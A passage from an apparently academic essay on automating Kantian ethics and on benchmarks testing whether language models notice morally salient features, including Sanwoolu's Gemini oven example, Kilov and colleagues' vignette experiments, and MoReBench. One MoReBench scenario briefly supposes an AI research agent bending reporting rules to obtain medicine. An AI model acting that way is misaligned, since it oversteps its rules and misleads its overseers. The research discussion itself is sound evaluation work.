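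Kim and colleagues' example of justified coercion shows how sensitive the results are to the way a plan is described. A pedestrian starts to cross a road to catch a bus and hasn't seen an oncoming car, and a bystander pulls him back. They say this respects his autonomy, because his plan was to cross if no cars were coming, and the bystander acts only because one is. If his plan were simply to cross and catch the bus, the same test would count the rescue as a violation of his autonomy. Nobody thinks the bystander should let go, and we choose the first description because we already understand what the pedestrian would want.

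### How much must a program know?

Singh thinks that Kantian ethics is easier to automate than its rivals because judging a maxim "has little to do with the circumstances of behavior" or with other contingent facts. A program that judged actions by their results would need data on the world before and after each action, and the task would grow with the number of people affected. A Kantian program needs only the structure of the maxim, which is the same for one person as for a million. Herman holds nearly the opposite view, that an agent must pick out the morally important features of her circumstances before she has a maxim worth testing.

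Singh is largely right about the test itself. The proof that lying is wrong uses a definition and one assumption about trust, and doesn't require predicting the consequences of any particular lie. The facts still matter more than "little" suggests, since Karli's verdict changed when one fact was missing. But a Kantian program could plausibly manage with fewer facts than a program that had to add up consequences.

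Herman has the better case about the whole task of applying a principle to a situation, and Singh's own remarks support her. Singh admits that a man called John Doe could get a maxim of lying for money past the test by writing his own name into it, and that the system cannot recognise a name as irrelevant. In another example, a man wants to marry a man. Critics say his maxim fails if it mentions only that both are men, because universal acceptance would end sexual reproduction. If the maxim is to marry the person he loves, it passes. The second version is better because people generally marry for love, a fact about a human institution that nobody could derive from the formula. Singh therefore calls defining the maxim "a central challenge" and says that social context must inform it.

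The test, as Millgram describes it, begins with identifying the maxim, and in every worked example here a person did this before the formal reasoning began. The examples do show that a machine can do the rest. Singh's program found proofs automatically and exposed an inconsistency that philosophers had apparently not discussed, so formal testing may be more reliable than human reasoning once the maxim is fixed. A Kantian who says that no machine could apply the categorical imperative would have to explain why testing a given maxim doesn't count as applying part of it.

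For now people choose the description, though the examples don't show that only people could. Olson thinks the choice probably requires moral intuition and judgment. Singh suggests rules of thumb for moral relevance or a system that learns to frame maxims from data, and Sanwoolu proposes that the categorical imperative itself should guide how people create maxims for AI. In Singh's example of a military drone deciding whether to bomb a weapons factory beside a hospital, the maxim mentions the hospital. If its writer had left the hospital out, the prover could not have added it.

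## Language models that learn salience from human text

Formal provers can test a maxim only after somebody has written it for them. Large language models can at least attempt both to find the maxim and to test it. They are networks trained on enormous amounts of human writing to predict what comes next, and a user can describe a situation to one in ordinary English and ask what the agent's maxim is. Human writing is full of remarks about what hurt, what was unfair and what somebody ought to have noticed, so a model might learn from it some of what a child learns from an upbringing.

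### Sanwoolu on self-attention

In *Kantian deontology for AI*, Sanwoolu (2025) argues that language models already have something that serves the same function as practical judgment. She accepts that no AI system is a moral agent in Kant's sense, because none has free will or gives itself laws. But she thinks an AI system could follow the formula of universal law in much the way a small child tells the truth because her parents told her to, before she understands why. To do so, the system would have to include the morally salient facts in its maxims. Sanwoolu thinks people do this through practical judgment, which depends on reflecting judgment, and that language models can do it through self-attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, the type of network they use.

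Self-attention lets a network interpret each word in the light of others. Sanwoolu's example is the word "lies" in "Speak no lies" and "He lies down". In simplified form, this is how a network handles it in "Speak no lies":

1. The network represents each word as a long list of numbers.
2. It computes a score for how much each word in the sentence bears on "lies". Suppose "speak" scores 2, "no" scores 1 and "lies" itself scores 0.
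3. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Here e² is about 7.39, e¹ is about 2.72 and e⁰ is 1, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
4. It mixes information from the three words in those proportions to make a new list of numbers for "lies". Most of the mixture comes from "speak", so the new list is closer to "falsehoods" than to "reclines".
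5. Further layers repeat the process with the new lists.

These scores are invented. A real network learns how to compute them during training, as it adjusts itself to predict text better.

Sanwoolu connects this to Kant's definition of judgment as placing a particular under a universal. A reader who understands both sentences has placed each use of "lies" under the right concept. A transformer does this too, so she concludes that self-attention plays the same role as judgment and suggests a capacity similar to practical judgment.

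The example doesn't support that much, because working out which sense of "lies" a sentence uses is different from noticing that someone is lying. A model could correctly interpret every word of "I'll pay you back by the first of the month" without detecting that the borrower has no money. A high weight means only that one word helps to interpret another. In "I must leave home tonight with my child", the weight between "leave" and "home" might be high whether the speaker is in danger or catching a flight.

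But self-attention doesn't prevent a model from learning moral salience either. The network learns whatever weights help it predict text, and a model that continued the caller's story well would probably have to mention where she was going to sleep. If cruel acts or urgent needs share a pattern that a finite learner can pick up, learning to predict text is one way to pick it up. People have to test a model to find out whether it has done so.

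### The inefficient oven

Sanwoolu told Gemini, Google's chatbot, that Harry had baked bread in an inefficient oven. She asked it to imagine itself as a Kantian, state Harry's maxim and say whether the maxim could be universalised. Gemini answered that Harry's maxim was to bake in an inefficient oven even though it wastes energy and resources. It added that resources would run out if everyone did this, and that Harry had therefore acted unethically.

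Most people would be surprised to learn that Harry had done anything wrong. We can easily conceive of a world in which everyone bakes in inefficient ovens, and Harry could still bake his loaf there. Sanwoolu criticises Gemini for adding up bad consequences, which isn't Kant's test, but she thinks a Kantian would also reject a maxim of using appliances regardless of their efficiency. Harry can't will it as a law because he may one day need the resources that everyone has used up. This argument depends on how much energy ovens waste and how scarce energy is, and her prompt included neither fact.

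Sanwoolu told Gemini only one thing about the oven, that it was inefficient, and Gemini treated this as a moral fault. This may be the same kind of error as turning down a loan because the signing falls on a Friday. Or Gemini may have responded like a student who assumes she is supposed to discuss the one odd adjective in an exam question. People usually mention a detail because it matters, and a request to apply the categorical imperative suggests that something in the story may be wrong. Under either explanation, Gemini did not have to pick out the inefficiency from other details. Sanwoolu would have learned more if she had called the oven blue, or had mentioned in passing that Harry took the flour from a neighbour's kitchen.

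When she asked for other possible maxims, Gemini listed three. By its assessment, using whatever appliances one has would probably fail, and using this oven because one can't afford a better one might pass or fail. Using it just this once, while working towards something more sustainable, would probably pass. Kant would have been suspicious of the last maxim, since he uses "only this once" to describe people who make exceptions for themselves.

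Sanwoolu interprets Gemini's maxim about money as a simulation of sensitivity to a morally relevant fact. But Gemini had not been given the information that Harry was poor, so the maxim only raised a possibility. This is still useful, because anyone who thinks of the possibility can ask Harry about it.

She grants that Gemini shows at best simulated sensitivity, which comes from statistical patterns, and that nobody had trained it to apply the categorical imperative. She suggests training it to do this by inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system observes someone's behaviour and infers the goals behind it. For example, it might observe a doctor who avoids a diabetes drug because the patient's other condition makes it dangerous. But observers see which drug the doctor chose, not everything the doctor considered. If the doctor overlooked something, a system that imitated the doctor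 well would overlook it too.

### How a vignette gives the answer away

Sanwoolu's sentence about Harry is a tiny example of what Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, call pre-highlighting. They describe five things that authors of test cases do to make the moral features obvious:

- They include only details whose moral importance is unmistakable.
- They use loaded verbs, such as "steal", "lie" or "save".
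- They frame the story as a dilemma, usually ending in a forced choice.
- They leave out anything striking but irrelevant, such as the weather or the furniture.
- They rely on readers to assume that whatever a story mentions must matter.

One published vignette begins with the statement that a policeman "faces a moral dilemma". He could start a project to remove graffiti, but it would mean covering up murals that have artistic value. Because the vignette mentions the murals and their value, readers don't have to notice this consideration for themselves.

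Much of the writing that models learn from has probably been edited in a similar way. Someone who tells a friend about a heartless letting agent will mention the woman and her child and leave out the colour of the carpet. A recording of the agent's whole working day would include many such irrelevant details. A model could therefore have learned from millions of stories about people in need and still have had little practice at noticing need among other details.

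### The experiments by Kilov and colleagues

Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments, one with published vignettes and the other with new ones in which they tried not to highlight the morally relevant details. They tested six models: GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, Gemini 1.5 Flash from Google, Llama 3.3 from Meta, and DeepSeek V3. Newer models had replaced all six by the time the proceedings version of the paper appeared in July 2026, so the results describe how systems from 2024 and early 2025 behaved.

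Each model read a vignette and listed up to five features that the person in it ought to consider. It then divided 100 points among them by importance, explained why each mattered, recommended an action, and said what further information might be relevant. Members of the public answered the same questions. Other members of the public then compared two answers at a time and chose the better one on each of the five tasks.

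The 12 published vignettes came from four earlier collections. In one vignette, a doctor in a war zone has only enough medicine for either a child or an elderly patient. Another is the case of Heinz, whose wife will die without a drug he can't afford. The researchers recruited 590 people to compare the answers and planned 2,016 comparisons, eight for every pair of competitors on every vignette.

For the other experiment, the researchers chose 30 stories from an unpublished pool of 351. They removed morally loaded language, added irrelevant details, and had an expert in moral philosophy select the best 12. This time 586 people compared the answers, which came from professional philosophers as well as the models and lay people.

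In one of the new vignettes, Ethan, a bisexual man, volunteers for a cat rescue and visits a home that has applied for a cat. It is a warm day after rain, and a train goes by outside. Boxes and bags cover the floors. Three thin children in threadbare clothes try to hug him. He reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat and tells his boss what he saw. She tells him not to tell anyone else. The vignette then asks what further action, if any, he should take. The reader has to recognize that the children matter more than the question of the cat.

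The researchers analysed the choices with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a score based on how often people preferred its answers. They set the score for the lay answers at 0. If a language model's score is β, people should prefer its answer to the lay answer with probability 1/(1 + e^−β). Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −0.35 at identifying features in the new vignettes, so people should prefer its answer with probability 1/(1 + 1.42), or about 41 per cent. The table shows the scores that differed significantly from 0, with the corresponding percentages.

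| Model | Identifying features, published vignettes | Identifying features, new vignettes | Weighting features, published vignettes | Weighting features, new vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.33 (58%) | no clear difference | +0.28 (57%) | no clear difference |
| o1 | +0.24 (56%) | no clear difference | +0.25 (56%) | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.17 (54%) | −0.14 (47%) | no clear difference | no clear difference |
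| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.14 (53%) | −0.35 (41%) | +0.18 (54%) | −0.34 (42%) |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | −0.21 (45%) | no clear difference | −0.17 (46%) |

On the published vignettes, four models were better than lay people at identifying morally salient features, and none did worse than lay people on any of the five tasks. On the new vignettes, no model was better than lay people at identifying these features, and three were worse. The models did as well as lay people at giving reasons and reaching conclusions, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did better at naming further information to look for.

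Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal, which fits Claude and DeepSeek well, since both went from ahead to behind. GPT-4o and o1 only lost their lead, and Llama was level both times. The differences are also modest, since even Claude's list of features would win about four comparisons in ten. DeepSeek's result is the least secure. The researchers made 35 comparisons with the lay answers (seven competitors on five tasks), and at the usual threshold one or two would look significant by chance.

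### Other explanations for the decline

Besides pre-highlighting, the experiments differed in whether their vignettes had been published. The published ones may have been in the models' training data, along with other people's discussions of them. Almost anyone who has read about the Heinz dilemma, for example, knows the expected answer. Because the new vignettes were unpublished, a model that had relied on memory would do worse on them even if they were just as heavily highlighted. A better test would give models two versions of the same unpublished story, one tidy and one cluttered.

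The lay answers also changed, and every score is relative to them. Twenty-two people wrote answers for each experiment. The researchers used only the best human answer to each vignette, preferring the most extensive and persuasive, but they used the first answer each model gave. Because the models were compared with the best of several people's answers, their success with the published vignettes is more impressive, and a model could score below the chosen answers on the new vignettes and still do better than a typical person.

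Style may have influenced the raters too. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that in future a model could rewrite the human answers, or people could rewrite the model's. They used GPT-4o, one of the models they tested, to rewrite the new vignettes, which might have given it an advantage.

Raters did not significantly prefer the philosophers' answers to the lay answers on any task, even though the philosophers were university specialists in moral philosophy and the researchers again picked the best answers. Perhaps philosophical training doesn't help people notice what matters in ordinary life, which would fit Herman's view that they learn to do so while growing up. Or perhaps the raters couldn't recognise a better answer when they saw one. If so, the experiment measured how well each answer matched what lay people already find salient, and raters would not have given an answer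 credit for mentioning something that lay people all overlook.

It is also unclear what kind of errors the models made. Raters chose the answer that "best identified the morally salient features", and an answer can fall short by leaving out something important or by including something irrelevant. In Ethan's case, an answer that discussed only the cat would leave out the children. Another might list the children, the clutter and the boss's instruction, but also the irrelevant fact that Ethan is bisexual. Raters could prefer a good human answer to either one. The invitation to name up to five features may have encouraged irrelevant details, and so may the ordinary assumption that details appear in a story for a reason. Kilov and colleagues have put the models' answers online, so someone could count the two kinds of error separately.

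The weighting scores are also hard to interpret, because raters judged how well each competitor weighted the features it had identified. If a model gives 20 of its 100 points to Ethan's sexuality, it has only 80 left for the children and everything else, so a mistake in identifying features becomes a mistake in weighting them. Claude and Gemini did worse on both tasks. DeepSeek did worse at identifying features but not clearly worse at weighting them, which is slight evidence that the two abilities are separable. Kilov and colleagues recommend giving every competitor the same list of features before testing how it weights them.

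The researchers also told each model in advance that they would ask about the story's moral aspects and wanted morally relevant features. Such a prompt can make a great difference, as it did for the psychopathic offenders who watched films of people being hurt. The new vignettes tested whether models could identify moral features among irrelevant ones when prompted, but not whether they would do so without the prompt.

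### Models that see the considerations but combine them badly

*MoReBench* (2025) offers another way to separate noticing from weighting. Fifty-three people with training in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging how a model reasons about 1,000 scenarios. Some criteria concern identifying the relevant considerations, and others explaining how they bear on one another. In one scenario, someone asks whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend cooked as a gesture of care. In another, an AI research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules.

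The researchers applied the criteria to what 14 models from 2025 wrote while working towards an answer, using 500 of the scenarios. On average, the models satisfied 52.7 per cent of the criteria for identifying considerations and 47.9 per cent of those for integrating them. (These averages come from the table of results for each model. The discussion in the paper gives lower ones.) All 14 did better at identifying than at integrating. Claude Opus 4.1 had the largest gap, with 52.8 per cent for identifying and 43.3 per cent for integrating.

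This suggests that these models had more trouble integrating considerations than identifying them, although the criteria for integrating may be harder to meet. A model also can't integrate a consideration it never identified, so the scoring probably counts some failures twice. The models satisfied between 32 and 69 per cent of the criteria for identifying considerations.

Two of the mistakes illustrate the difference between failing to notice something and failing to connect two things. In a dilemma about using AI for mental health support, Gemini 2.5 Flash left out the patients. In a case about AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not mention that pupils who rely too much on a tutor may soon play worse in tournaments.

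A score of about half is better than it sounds. When experts wrote what they considered high-quality reasoning for 30 of the scenarios, it scored only 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also tend to release summaries of a model's reasoning instead of the full text, so a model may have considered a point that the summary left out. Another language model did the grading, and its grades agreed with those of human experts fairly well but not perfectly.

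*MoReBench* also includes 150 scenarios that require the model to reason according to one of five moral theories. The models did best with Kantian reasoning, averaging 65.9 per cent, and almost as well with utilitarian reasoning. They did worse with Aristotle's virtue ethics, averaging 58 per cent. The models were therefore comparatively good at Kantian reasoning on request, though they had some trouble bringing considerations together, as one might expect if the two abilities are partly separate.

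The researchers also compared the scores with results on tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and found almost no correlation. If this holds up, a model that reasons better about mathematics will not automatically reason better about moral cases. But with only 14 models, they could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

Some tests give the model all the relevant features, so they measure only how it weighs them. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview from the laboratory where Kilov works, describes a study by Ahmad and Takemoto (2025) of whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. GPT-4 favoured the same groups as people did, but it treated those preferences almost as rules. On a scale where 1 would mean that a feature settled every case, features that moved people's choices by about 0.6 moved GPT-4's by more than 0.9.

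### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can also reach a good verdict by responding to a feature that only happens to accompany the morally relevant one. Kilov and colleagues cite 2022 work by Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman, who reversed models' moral verdicts by rewording a case without changing its moral content. MINT Lab reports a milder form of this problem in later models, which gave the same answer to reworded versions of a dilemma only 60 to 80 per cent of the time.

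A language model's verdict can change with the wording of the prompt, even when the new wording leaves out nothing important. This resembles Anscombe's problem of relevant descriptions, except that the person who writes the prompt chooses the description, not the model. A letting agent who asked such a model for advice might get a sterner answer if he wrote "I turned away a mother with nowhere to go" than if he wrote "I let the flat to the first caller with a deposit, though another caller was homeless". He could try both wordings and keep the answer he preferred.

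A study by Nunes and colleagues (2024) comes closer to testing whether a sound principle leads to sound judgments about cases. They gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 one questionnaire about abstract moral values and another about concrete actions. Each model was fairly consistent within each questionnaire. But according to MINT Lab, the values a model endorsed accounted for only 1 to 10 per cent of the variation in its judgments about actions. For people the figure was higher but still modest, at 17 to 38 per cent. The models' results may reflect a form of lopsided application, in which a model endorses fairness but fails to recognise some of the unfair acts it reads about. A model could also recognise those acts but give fairness too little weight, and the questionnaires don't show which happened.

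In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues distinguish moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if its outputs are morally appropriate, and it is competent if it produces them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The difference matters most in untested cases, where a proxy may no longer match the consideration it stands for. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where a co-author works, gives the allocation of organs for transplant as a decision for which people would first need to know whether a model is competent.

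The distinction is close to Kant's contrast between acting from duty and merely acting in accordance with it, though less demanding. A competent model has to respond to the caller's need, but it doesn't have to respect the moral law or feel anything.

Haas and colleagues recommend adversarial and confirmatory tests. For a model that screens a letting firm's calls, an adversarial test might pair a woman who calmly says she has to be out by tonight with another who sobs because she has lost a parking permit. A model that relied on tone of voice would misjudge both calls. A confirmatory test could change one fact, such as whether the first woman has a sister nearby with a spare room, and check that the model's advice changed accordingly.

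### Noticing in the middle of another task

All the tests described so far give the model a moral question to answer. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) found in *Beyond Verdicts* that nearly everyone tests models this way. They reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the moral abilities of language models. Researchers asked models for a verdict in all but one of the papers, and almost all the papers used scenarios with the relevant features already picked out. Only three papers tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information.

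The reviewers counted 23 papers that tested moral sensitivity, but they use the term for both identifying the features that matter and weighing them. Some of these papers only changed a detail in a scenario and checked whether the model's verdict changed too. If it didn't, the model might have missed the detail, or identified it and treated it as making no difference.

Snoswell and colleagues write that pre-packaged cases do 99 per cent of the work for the model. This is a figure of speech, and experiments by Kilov and colleagues, who include all three reviewers, suggest that it is exaggerated. When the researchers removed much of the packaging, three of the six models still gave answers about as good as hand-picked human ones. However, the new vignettes were only a paragraph or two long, each concerned a single episode, and most ended by asking what somebody should do. One describes a teenager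 driving too fast and then asks whether the woman who saw her should tell the girl's father, so the problem is easy to identify.

The reviewers judged that only one of the 69 papers, *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021), gave a model a raw stream of information to search for moral features. It studied agents playing text adventure games, where chances to do harm came up as the agents tried to make progress. MINT Lab reports that steering the agents with a language model's moral judgments reduced immoral behaviour by 39 per cent, and the agents played just as well. This is encouraging, but it is more like the letting firm's questionnaire than an alert member of staff, because the researchers had arranged for a moral check on what the agents did and the agents didn't need to recognise that one was called for.

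Snoswell and colleagues propose using the records that working AI agents already produce, including the data they receive, their reasoning and their actions. Researchers would give a model long stretches of these records, not just the moment when something went wrong, and see whether it recognised a moral issue. The reviewers finished searching in July 2025, so their count leaves out any later tests of this kind.

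A letting firm could run a small version of the test. Without mentioning ethics, it might ask a model to recommend ways to fill flats faster based on a month of call transcripts, including the call from the woman who had to leave home that night. The model might only recommend shorter calls, or it might also say that somebody should ring her back. The firm would need to include plenty of calls in which nothing was wrong, because a model that raised the alarm about every caller would also flag her.
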